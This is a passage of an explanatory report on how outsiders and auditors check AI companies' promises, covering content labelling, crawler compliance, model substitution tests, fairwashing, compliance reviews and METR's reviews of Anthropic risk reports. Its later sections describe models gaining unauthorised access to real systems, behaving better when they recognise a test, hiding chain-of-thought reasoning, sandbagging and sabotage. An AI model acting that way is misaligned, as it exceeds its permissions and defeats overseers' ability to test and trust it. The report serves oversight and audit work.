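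The Washington Post tested platforms with one AI-generated video, and the test is recorded in the AI Incident Database. None of the platforms preserved the video's Content Credentials or let users see them. Only YouTube indicated that the video was not real, in a description that viewers had to click to read. A test with one video can show that this failure happens, but not how often.

Whether any of this amounts to a broken promise depends on the wording. A LinkedIn executive had said the company was "committed to fostering" an experience in which "everyone can accurately identify AI-generated images and video". A labelling rate of 67% is well short of that, but the statement includes no deadline or threshold, and "fostering" describes an effort. It is fair to conclude that the platforms advertised labelling as a protection long before it worked reliably.

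The law has since given testers firmer criteria for deciding whether a company passes. According to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), since 2 August 2026 large providers in California have had to put hidden marks in AI-generated images, video and audio, offer users the option of a visible mark, and publish a free detection tool. Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS promptly looked for the tools at 13 companies. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that seven companies did not appear to have one, and that only one of the other six had a tool that recognised every test image from the company's own generator.

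A missing public tool is much stronger evidence of noncompliance than a missing New York bias audit, because a tool that the public can't find is not public. The remaining doubt is whether a given provider is covered, since California's rule applies to providers with at least a million monthly users, and the testers had to estimate that from commercial traffic data. The EU's deadline for making AI-generated content detectable followed on 2 December 2026 and applies to providers of any size, so testers should be able to tell more easily who is covered in the next audit.

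### Watching the crawlers

AI companies use automated programs called crawlers, or bots, to collect web pages for training models and answering questions. A website can post a file called robots.txt that lists which bots may visit which pages. Bots can ignore this file, but many operators publicly promise that theirs will obey it. This promise is unusually easy to check because the website's own server log records every visit, and the company doesn't control that log.

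Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, ran an experiment on a busy website at their university. Every two weeks, they replaced its robots.txt file with a stricter one. The original barely restricted anyone. They first asked bots to wait 30 seconds between pages, then asked most bots to keep to one section of the site, and finally asked most to stay out altogether. They compared each bot's behaviour under each file with its behaviour under the original, which matters because a slow bot may keep to a 30-second delay without having read the request.

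The score for the delay was the share of gaps between visits that lasted at least 30 seconds. The score for the total ban was the share of a bot's requests that were for robots.txt, the only file it was still allowed to fetch. The table gives the results for five AI-related bots.

| Bot and operator | Promised to obey? | 30-second delay | One section only | Total ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazonbot (Amazon) | Yes | 97.3% | 100% | 100% |
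| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | Yes | 48.0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | Yes | 63.4% | 30.5% | 100% |
| Applebot (Apple) | Yes | 84.1% | 44.4% | 4.3% |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | No | 39.8% | 0% | 2.8% |

Across all types of bot, an operator's promise to obey was some guide to whether its bot did. Of the 18 bots in the detailed results whose operators had made this promise, 11 scored above 90% under the total ban and six scored below 5%. The five bots whose operators had not made it all scored 38% or lower.

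Applebot's behaviour hardly changed from one file to the next. This looks like the clearest case of a broken promise, but it has an innocent explanation. Apple has told website owners that if a file names Google's crawler but not Apple's, Applebot will follow the rules for Google's. The two strictest files named only Google's crawler of the two, and they let it in. If Applebot was following those rules, it did what Apple said it would, and the pass rule was wrong. The delay is also hard to judge. It is not part of the official robots.txt standard, so whether ignoring it breaks a promise depends on what each operator said about delays.

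An earlier, smaller study, *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2024), avoided the Applebot problem by using two websites. One banned all bots with a general rule, and the other banned AI crawlers by name. The researchers watched both sites for six months and also asked chatbots to fetch pages from them, to test the bots that visit only at a user's request. According to Kim and colleagues' summary, seven AI bots visited, and all obeyed the bans except Bytespider, the only one whose operator had not promised to.

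Server logs also have weaknesses. A bot states its own name, so a stranger can pose as GPTBot and give OpenAI a bad record. Kim and colleagues looked for visits from unexpected networks and found signs of this for 18 bots, but usually fewer than five suspicious visits each, too few to explain most of the violations. A company could also crawl without giving its name, which is harder to catch because the logs would not link those visits to it. Many AI bots went more than a week without rereading robots.txt, so some visits that broke a new rule may have come from bots that had not yet fetched it. The researchers also dropped any bot with fewer than five visits under any of the robots.txt files, which would exclude a compliant bot that read the ban once and left.

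### Asking the companies instead

The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, took the opposite approach when it reviewed the AI Election Accord, which technology companies signed at the Munich Security Conference in February 2024. The companies had promised to combat deceptive AI content in that year's elections. In December 2024 the Center emailed them to ask what they had done about each commitment, and said it would use their written answers to judge whether they had kept them. If a company had also signed the White House commitments, the Center asked about those too.

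The replies are typical disclosure evidence. Schrantz (2025), answering for Amazon, listed red-teaming, industry memberships and a security certification. The chip designer Arm sent a paragraph about its work on content standards, and the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs sent a link to a blog post. A list of activities does not show whether any of them reduced the number of deceptive videos.

Some of the companies' letters contain claims that an outsider could have tested in an afternoon. Amazon wrote that its image generator adds an invisible watermark and Content Credentials to its pictures. Google wrote that it had restricted the election questions its Gemini chatbot would answer. A checker could have generated 59 pictures with Amazon's tool, or put 59 randomly chosen election questions to Gemini, and compared the results with the letters. Asking first and then testing is better than doing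 either alone, because a letter commits the company to a specific claim.

In its answer on protecting model weights, Google described its secure infrastructure, its security framework and an industry coalition it had helped to found. This may all be true, but no outsider can test whether these measures keep the weights safe.

### Out of reach, and out of bounds

Probe tests work only on conduct that the public can encounter directly. They can't show who has access to model weights, how staff use an unreleased model inside the company, whether a safety team can block a release, or whether the tests in a safety framework took place before the launch. An outsider could try to break in and copy the weights, but that would be a crime, and a failed attempt wouldn't show that other intruders would fail. Checking these promises requires inside access or evidence from people who have it.

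Even tests that look lawful can put the tester at risk. Gleave points out that trying to get harmful outputs from a model breaks the developers' usage policies. Some companies offer researchers a safe harbour, a promise not to pursue those who report faults in good faith, but it may not clearly cover jailbreaks, because many security-reporting schemes exclude them. The tests critics most want, such as whether a model will help a stranger make a weapon, are therefore among the riskiest to run without permission. Testers can reduce the risk by asking for permission, but then the company knows a test is coming.

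Generating a harmless picture, reading a public website or logging visits to one's own server carries much less risk. Before going further, a tester should read the terms of service, take legal advice, use only their own accounts and data, and stop as soon as there is enough evidence. Wright and colleagues set a similar limit to protect their students, who searched for jobs but never applied. The students would therefore have missed any required notices that employers sent only to applicants.

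## Checking that the system tested is the system in use

Probe tests examine the product the public gets, but most published safety results come from tests on a version the company chose, often before release. Those results may not apply if the company later serves a different version. Model substitution means serving users a different model or configuration from the one the company tested or advertised. It can be deliberate deception, a way to save money or a routine update, and outsiders may not be able to tell which.

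### Volkswagen on the road

The best-known example of a product that behaved differently under test comes from the car industry. American regulators certify a car's emissions in a laboratory, where the car follows a set driving cycle on rollers. Thompson, Carder and colleagues at West Virginia University instead fitted portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads in California. They reported in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014) that one car emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times. Both cars had stayed under the limit on the official cycle in a Californian regulator's laboratory.

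Faults and cold starts did not explain the high emissions. None of the cars showed a fault code, and the road tests began with warm engines, which normally emit less than a cold engine at the start of the official cycle. The third car met the limit on every type of route except hilly rural roads. Thompson and colleagues did not name the cars and limited their conclusions to the three they had tested. The university's news service, WVU Today, later identified the two high emitters as Volkswagens in *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015).

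The study prompted regulators to investigate. In September 2015, sixteen months after the report, Volkswagen admitted that its cars contained software that detected official tests and turned the emissions controls fully on only during them, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, a joint release by the federal and Californian regulators. About 590,000 vehicles were affected, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

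The university researchers' road tests revealed a gap between two sets of results, but finding the cause took regulators who could demand an explanation. Similarly, people who test AI services from outside can often show that two systems differ, but can rarely show why.

### Llama 4 on the leaderboard

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone could download. The launch announcement, reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, advertised a score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two models' answers. That experimental version was different from the one people could download.

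LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the experimental version's answers in these were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to suit human preferences (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena also tightened its policy and tested the ordinary version, which came 32nd, according to a post quoted in Techedt's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

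Meta said that it experiments "with all types of custom variants" and that this one was optimised for chat. According to the news report preserved in the AI Incident Database, LMArena's rules did not explicitly forbid such a submission. Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name, but heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that the company gave no notice that the score did not apply to the free model. A Meta vice-president denied a separate accusation that the company had trained the model on benchmark questions.

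Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the team had used different models for different benchmarks and that the results "were fudged a little bit". The interview, reported in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, was highly critical of Meta, but his remarks match what LMArena had already found.

Meta therefore broke no explicit rule and did not hide the experimental label, yet many readers would have assumed that the score was for the model they could download. The claim was about popularity, but a company could present safety results in the same way. A checker should copy the exact version name from every test report and look for it in the product's documentation. The name is often missing, and auditors interviewed for *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024) reported that companies often omitted details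 such as model versions or disclosed only part of them.

### How to test whether two models are the same

When the documentation doesn't settle the matter, a tester can compare the answers. The difficulty is that language models choose their words partly at random, so even one model will answer the same question differently each time. The tester therefore has to compare two samples of answers:

1. Choose a set of prompts and collect several answers to each from a reference, such as the published weights running on the tester's own computer.
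2. Send the same prompts to the service, with the same settings, and collect the same number of answers.
3. Calculate a distance between the two samples.
4. Mix all the answers for each prompt together, split them at random into two groups and calculate the distance again. Repeat this a thousand times or so.
5. Count how often the random splits gave a distance at least as large as the real one. If that happened less often than a limit set in advance, such as 1% of the time, conclude that the service differs from the reference.

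One suitable distance is the maximum mean discrepancy. It equals the average similarity between answers within the reference sample, plus the average similarity within the service's sample, minus twice the average similarity between answers from different samples. If both samples come from the same model, the result should be close to zero.

Suppose a prompt asks for a colour, and two answers have a similarity of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The reference gives "blue" eight times and "red" twice, while the service gives each answer five times. The average similarity is 0.64 within the first sample, 0.44 within the second and 0.50 between them, so the distance is about 0.09. Random splits of these 20 answers give a distance at least that large 35% of the time, so this result isn't good evidence that the service differs from the reference. If each source gave 100 answers in the same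 proportions, fewer than one in 10,000 random splits would give a distance as large as the one between the two samples.

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compared answers by counting the positions where both had the same character or token (a word or part of a word). They first tried this on models they had compressed or watermarked themselves. With an average of ten answers per prompt, a typical test had a 77.4% chance of detecting the change. They then tested nine companies that sold access to Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. An endpoint (one model at one company) passed if its answers matched those from Meta's published weights at either of two standard levels of numerical precision. Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed.

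| Company | Endpoints tested | Endpoints that differed |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4 | 4 |
| Amazon | 4 | 3 |
| Groq | 4 | 2 |
| Fireworks | 4 | 1 |
| Replicate | 2 | 1 |
| Azure, Deepinfra and Together | 4 each | 0 |
| Anyscale | 1 | 0 |

Gao and colleagues limited the false-alarm rate to 1%, so chance would account for less than one of the eleven failures. They disclose that Liang co-founded Together, whose endpoints all passed, and say that none of the companies saw the results before publication. Sceptics can repeat the work, because the code is public and each audit cost less than a dollar.

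### Why a difference may be innocent

A company can fail the test without having swapped in another model. Many providers compress a model by storing its weights with less precision, which saves memory and money but slightly changes the answers. A provider may also add a watermark, adjust the model for its customers or apply a setting incorrectly. When Gao and colleagues wrote, only Fireworks and Together had disclosed optimisations that alter the answers.

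The size of a difference doesn't show its cause either. Perplexity's version of one Llama model differed from Meta's weights about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. But Perplexity's sample answers were unusually similar to one another, which a lower randomness setting could explain.

A difference between the tested system and the one in use matters for safety even when the company isn't trying to deceive anyone. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) warn in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that compression or further training might unintentionally affect a model's safety. If a company tested the full model but serves a compressed one, the fair conclusion is that the published results don't cover the version in use. The company can fix this by disclosing the compression and repeating the safety tests on the compressed model.

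Cai and colleagues also examined how much these methods miss. They trained four kinds of text classifier to tell compressed models from the originals, and all of them did about as well as guessing at random. Asking a model to identify itself revealed its family at best, and almost never its size or whether the provider had compressed it. Benchmarks were not much better, since one 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 78.2% on a test of general knowledge before compression and 77.8% after. Gao and colleagues' method was also weak when the compressed model supplied only a fifth of the answers.

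Tests can also raise false alarms. With the randomness switched off, the same model should in theory always give the same answer to the same question. Cai and colleagues put 100 questions to local copies of two models and to commercial services offering the same models, and the outputs never matched exactly, probably because of differences in hardware and software. A mismatch alone therefore doesn't prove that a provider has substituted a different model.

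### Newer tests

Newer tests try to separate these ordinary differences from a change of model. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, scores each answer by how surprising its words are to the advertised model, compared with what that model would normally produce:

*z* = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

A provider's settings tend to shift the scores of all its answers together, whereas a different model makes individual answers stand out. The method therefore adjusts for the overall shift and counts the answers that still score above 3. It flags a provider only if this count is higher than settings alone would normally produce.

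On 26 endpoints that the researchers classed as honest, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When another model supplied 10% of the answers, the new method detected it with 200 requests at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 experiments. An adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test detected none of these partial substitutions once the researchers had recalibrated it to tolerate the same honest variation. The new method did worst on earlier releases of the same model, which are a real concern when checking whether a safety result still applies.

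*API-TAIL* requires the model's weights, which outsiders don't have for closed models such as Claude or GPT. For these, *KBF* (2026) compares a reseller's answers with those of the developer's official service, using questions near the limits of what the model knows. It caught all 155 substitutions in its experiments and raised no false alarms in 16 controls, although with so few controls the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 17%.

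Researchers disagree about what should count as a substitution. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) leaves out changes to settings such as reasoning effort, because such changes bring a reseller no extra profit when customers pay by the token. That is sensible for a customer worried about being overcharged, but someone checking a safety claim should include these changes, since a model may behave differently when it reasons less.

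Passing a test is also limited evidence that a service provides the model it claims to. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers, warns that a pass is not proof, because the test covers only the questions in the sample.

Most of this research uses the developer as the trusted reference and checks resellers against it. A checker who doubts the developer needs another reference. An outside tester with access before release could save several hundred answers and compare them with the public version's answers after launch. A difference would show which results need repeating, but it would not prove misconduct, because developers often improve safeguards between testing and release.

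### Fairwashing

A company that knows who the auditor is can mislead the auditor without changing what customers receive. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) gave that name to promoting the false impression that a machine-learning model respects ethical values. In their scenario, a company that fears an audit of its complex model shows the auditor a simple set of rules that supposedly explains the model's decisions. The rules agree with the real model in most cases but look fairer.

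Suppose a lender's model approves 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. An explanation that approves 50 of each could agree with the model on 180 of the 200 decisions, or 90%, yet show no gap between men and women when the real gap is 20 points. An explanation can therefore agree closely with the model and still be misleading, so the auditor also has to measure the gap in the model's actual decisions.

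Aïvodji and colleagues showed that such explanations were possible on real data about incomes and criminal reoffending. A follow-up, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021), found that a misleading explanation could also fit cases other than those it was built to explain, which makes detection harder. Neither study found a company doing this, but they show that an auditor should not accept an explanation just because it fits.

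The same problem arises when the auditor sees answers instead of explanations. European law now requires some platforms to give auditors access, often through an interface that the platform runs. In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) prove that an auditor who has only this interface can't detect that a platform has substituted a fair-looking system for the real one if the answers meet the fairness standard, because a system that really was fair would give the same answers. Asking more questions through the same interface doesn't help, just as repeating the laboratory test wouldn't have exposed Volkswagen.

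### Comparing the auditor's answers with ordinary use

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose checking the audit interface against a second source that reflects what ordinary users get, such as the platform's public website. The auditor matches cases from the two sources and counts the disagreements. Some will occur even if the platform is honest, because the records rarely match exactly. For instance, the audit interface may state an applicant's gender while the public one shows only a first name, so the auditor has to guess the gender from the name.

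If the matching is correct with probability *p*, an honest platform produces disagreements at a rate of 1 − *p*. If the platform has altered a proportion *γ* of its answers to the auditor, the expected rate is

*γp* + (1 − *γ*)(1 − *p*)

In the paper's example, a method for guessing gender from French names is right 94.2% of the time. Among 127 matched cases, an honest platform would produce about seven disagreements, with less than a 5% chance of more than 12. A platform that had altered 32% of its answers would produce about 43.

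In simulations, the chance of detection at those settings was 70%. This is much lower than the formula implies, so the exact figures are a poor basis for planning a real audit. The principle is still sound, because a platform that alters enough answers to look fair also creates disagreements between those answers and the ones its public service gives.

The method works only if the platform does not recognise the auditor on the public site. Otherwise, the second source is no better than the first. The two sources must also be comparable, and the auditor must estimate the matching error from independent data, such as a census, because a platform that supplied the estimate could make real manipulation look like ordinary error. The experiments used a simulated platform and public datasets, so nobody yet knows how well the method would work on a live service.

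Comparability is the hardest assumption to meet with chatbots. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of AI product recommendations, found that developer interfaces and the corresponding consumer products differed in whether they displayed sources and which ones they displayed. An honest company's developer interface and consumer product may therefore give different results for reasons unrelated to the audit.

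An auditor could still compare how often a chatbot refuses harmful requests in each channel. If it refused 190 of 200 requests from the auditor but only 160 of the same 200 from ordinary accounts, chance would be very unlikely to explain the difference. The auditor should then ask the company which filters and instructions apply to each channel before drawing conclusions about its motives.

### Fingerprints, deployment records and retests

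Comparing answers can only show that substitution is more or less likely. A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, gives firmer evidence. It is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different string. A company can publish the fingerprint of a model's weights when it tests them, without publishing the weights themselves. An auditor with inside access can later calculate the fingerprint of the deployed file and check whether the two match.

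A matching fingerprint shows that two files are identical, but not that the company's servers used that file to answer a particular user. It also does not cover the hidden instructions, filters and settings around the model. A compressed copy would have a different fingerprint even if it behaved almost identically, so the company should register a fingerprint for each version it serves.

Special hardware can provide evidence that a particular file produced the answers. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that can give outsiders evidence of which software and weights it is running. Cai and colleagues found that using one slowed a small Llama model's output by 15% when it handled a single request, but by less than 3% with 64 at once. They consider this the most robust protection against substitution, though outsiders must trust the hardware's manufacturer and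 the provider must be willing to adopt it. Outsiders also need a trustworthy list of approved fingerprints, or they will know only that the hardware ran some unidentified file.

A signed deployment record would cover the parts that a weight fingerprint omits. Each entry would state when a version went live, which users received it, and the fingerprints of its weights, instructions and filters. The company would sign each entry digitally and file a copy with an outside body, so that nobody could rewrite it without being noticed. The record would still be disclosure evidence, because a signature proves who made a statement but not whether it is true. But a specific, dated entry is much easier to disprove than a general assurance that the company tests its models.

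Retests can show when such a record is incomplete. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a cheap way to decide when to run them. Some services reveal the probability the model gave to each word it might have chosen, and these probabilities shift when the model changes. The researchers checked 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes at 29 of them. They estimated that the method costs $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test.

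A tester can't tell from a change in probabilities whether the model has become more dangerous, so each alarm should lead to a rerun of the original safety tests under the original pass rule. The researchers also asked some providers about the changes. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, and Nebius AI added that it makes changes regularly. With a deployment record, a tester could look up the change instead of relying on the provider to explain it.

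## Auditors with access inside the company

A deployment record is useful only if somebody can compare it with what the company did, and outsiders mostly can't. In a compliance review, someone with inside access examines whether a company followed its own safety framework. The reviewer can find out, for instance, what happened to an unwelcome test result.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a compliance review from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough to control the danger. The distinction matches the two kinds of decoupling. A compliance review can reveal that staff ignore a rule, but it takes an adequacy review to show that a rule achieves nothing even when staff follow it. When a company announces an "independent review", a checker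 should therefore find out which kind it was.

### Carrying out a compliance review

Suppose a framework says that before each model is released, a team outside the product group must run dangerous-capability tests on the final version and approve the results in writing. The reviewer starts by setting the period under review and finding the version of the framework that was in force on the date of each decision. A review of a single year may need several versions.

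The reviewer next turns the wording into a list of specific checks, which Homewood and colleagues call a control framework. The invented clause yields at least four: that the team sat outside the product group, that it ran every test, that it ran them on the released version, and that it signed before the release. Working straight from the original text takes less work, but almost any conduct can satisfy a vague clause. It is best to agree the list with the company before opening any records, while neither side knows which readings will favour it.

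Homewood and colleagues sort the evidence auditors can use into four kinds. Structural information, such as organisation charts, describes how the company intends to govern itself. Procedural information includes internal reports and system documentation. Operational information shows how staff carry out the procedures, and technical information comes from the models, code and monitoring systems themselves. An organisation chart can show that a testing team exists, but auditors need the other kinds of evidence to check whether the team did its work in time.

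The reviewer should first ask for a complete list of releases, including models that only staff use, and check it against the company's deployment system, because decisions missing from the list can't be sampled. An incomplete list can be an honest mistake. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts of model activity, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff assembling transcripts for an outside evaluator in August found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no more of similar severity.

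**Interviews.** Staff may know that a signature was a formality, but they have many reasons to keep quiet. Homewood and colleagues list fear of retaliation, doubt that speaking up would change anything, pay that depends on the company's success, and worry about confidentiality agreements. The reviewer should choose the interviewees, talk to them privately, and get the company to state in writing what interviewees are free to discuss. It also helps to ask them what happened during a particular release before showing them the paperwork.

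Reviewers can trace decisions by following individual releases through the company's records in both directions. They can start from the deployment log and look for the approval behind each release, which exposes releases that nobody approved. A reviewer who started from the file of approvals would never see these. They can also work forward from a worrying test result to find out whether anyone acted on it.

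Suppose a company made 40 release decisions in a year and skipped the approval for four of them. A reviewer who traces 10 at random has a 70% chance of catching at least one of the four, and one who traces 20 has a 95% chance. Most companies make so few major releases that a reviewer can trace them all.

Auditors can also use the four labels suggested for scorecards ("met", "failed", "unknown" and "not applicable"), but they should grade each failure by seriousness, because a test that finished three days late is less serious than one that never took place. They should record whether the company had already found and reported the failure, and use "unknown" where the company refused a request for records.

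Before publication, the company gets a fixed period to correct factual errors and protect real secrets, but it has no say over the grades. The published report should give the framework version, the number of decisions traced and people interviewed, every refused request, and the general nature of anything removed.

Homewood and colleagues also describe a "minimalist" review, in which an accounting firm looks only at structural information, uses the framework's own wording and publishes nothing, while the company only acknowledges that a review took place. It would cost little, but an outsider would learn almost nothing from it, and the company could still advertise itself as independently reviewed. Their "comprehensive" version is an annual review that uses all four kinds of evidence and a detailed control framework, delays certain actions until the company complies in key areas, and ends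 in a public summary. Only a review close to this one could reveal that a company's daily practice differed from its written policy.

#### Who could do the work

No single type of organisation has all the skills an audit needs. In Homewood and colleagues' comparison, the Big Four accounting firms rate highly for compliance reviews, risk management and handling secrets, but poorly for AI expertise. Specialist evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, know the technology but, as of 2025, had never done a compliance review. The obvious solution is to pair the two, although shared work can leave it unclear who is responsible for a missed breach.

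Each reviewer also creates another way for secrets to leak. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. METR's *Updates* mention two incidents at METR in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. Security is still a poor reason to refuse reviewers access, because companies can limit the risk by logging which files a reviewer opens and keeping the most sensitive documents in a supervised room.

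### What an assurance level tells the reader

Two audits can reach the same conclusion but deserve very different amounts of trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this difference. The table gives their main features and the limits that follow from them.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
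|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information that the company provides | Whether claims about a particular system hold up, if that information is accurate | Whether the company as a whole works safely, or left something out |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's own statements | Whether practice across the company fits its claims | That nobody organised a serious deception |
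| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still, across all relevant systems and processes | The same, with greater confidence | That nobody organised a serious deception |
| AAL-4 | Methods that would work even if the company tried to deceive | That no deception large enough to matter took place | That the company will behave the same way next month |

Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. They recommend it as a starting point for all developers of advanced models and want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. They consider the top two levels impossible for now, for both technical and organisational reasons, so an auditor who claims today to have ruled out deliberate deception is claiming too much.

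The limit in the last row applies at every level. Companies change their models, filters and staff constantly, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding to expire when any of those conditions is no longer met. They suggest combining periodic audits of things that change slowly, such as governance, with automatic monitoring of things that change quickly.

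Several of the co-authors work for organisations that might carry out the audits, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, so their enthusiasm for auditing deserves slightly less weight. But the levels are still useful, because when a company cites an audit, people can ask what level it was.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The longest public series of reviews by auditors with inside access covers Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR mainly reviews the reports' adequacy, meaning whether Anthropic's evidence supports its conclusion, and says little about whether staff followed the Responsible Scaling Policy step by step.

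| Review | What METR saw | What the public could not see | Verdict | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 (pilot) | Unredacted report, internal critique, written and spoken answers | Short passages about training and differences between models | Risk low, evidence adequate overall | Anthropic revised several claims |
| March 2026 | Unredacted report, internal critique, answers to more than two dozen questions | Five passages | Risk very low but not negligible, several supporting claims weak | Anthropic revised the report and METR reviewed it again |
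| May 2026 | A supplement with survey questions and monitoring results | Details of the survey and internal tests | Risk very low, but the report did not adequately support this | METR expected Anthropic to correct a miscounted survey answer |
| October 2026 | Only the internal version of the report | Examples that bore on monitoring | Risk probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited | METR expected different terms for later reviews |

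#### The pilot

The pilot covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic shared its draft on 20 August, and METR published its review ten weeks later (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025).

METR's most useful tool was an "assurance checklist", a list of the assumptions its judgement would depend on. Anthropic had to confirm or deny each one and briefly explain why. The assumptions included that Anthropic had not trained the model to hide a dangerous ability, that nobody had seen the model deliberately underperform in tests, and that the company wasn't withholding anything its researchers would consider essential. METR also asked Anthropic to show its employees the answers. The checklist doesn't prove that the answers are true, but it gets the company to make specific statements about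 things it might otherwise not mention, and staff can recognise if those statements are wrong.

One answer turned out to be doubtful. Anthropic first indicated that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Penalising a model for what it writes there may teach it to hide its reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report. This looks like an honest mistake, but a reviewer who had accepted the first answer would have repeated it.

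METR checked the company's checklist answers less thoroughly. It asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers, and Anthropic invited volunteers through its internal messaging system. By publication, METR had interviewed one person, whose account showed no substantial inconsistencies. If a fifth of the relevant staff had known of a problem, interviewing one employee at random would have had only a 20% chance of reaching someone who knew, and volunteers are not a random sample.

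Anthropic also showed METR what it planned to hide from the public and let it comment on whether the reasons were good. METR thought the redactions were reasonable but asked for a summary of two of them, which Anthropic added. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones.

#### Two reviews in spring 2026

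In March, METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". Its main doubt was about Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. METR also noted minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and inferred that there might be more. It said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

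By then, Anthropic had revised its report. METR reviewed both versions, published both reviews and recommended the review of the original. Publishing reviews of both versions is a good rule for any auditor, because if only the corrected version remains available, the public sees a sound report and never learns what the original was like before an outsider read it.

The May review was much harsher. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 could not automate research and development, relying mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff. The key question was whether the model could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several faults in the survey:

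- The lowest answer on offer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen such answers are compatible with a risk of 1% or of 49%.
- The survey's title and introduction told staff that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a danger level, and one heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see".
- Five of the 16 at first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, but did not do the same for those whose answers implied low risk. This could correct mistakes in only one direction.
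- One of the five never directly answered the question, yet Anthropic wrote that "none of the participants" believed the model met the threshold.

METR saw no sign that the follow-up messages had strongly pressured anyone, although it had received only summaries of them. It found that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion, but still agreed that the risk was very low because METR's own tests and months of public use also suggested this. In its account of the original review, METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had had only Anthropic's evidence.

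A reviewer should always distinguish between finding that the risk is low and finding that the company has shown that the risk is low. A press officer can truthfully quote the first finding and leave out the second.

Weeks of public use without a major incident are evidence about a released model's safety, but a model that only the company's staff can use has no such record. A reviewer of such a model depends much more on the company's own evidence, which METR had found inadequate in May.

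#### October 2026

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's August 2026 report. The reviewers called their work "relatively lightweight" because it drew only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training (training meant to make a model pursue its developers' aims). They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than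 the public evidence suggested.

A risk that is low because the models' abilities are weak will not stay low, since the company is working to make its models more capable. The verdict sounds much like the pilot's, but the reasons had changed. In 2025 METR found the evidence in Anthropic's report rigorous enough overall to support the conclusion, but a year later it agreed largely in spite of the company's methods.

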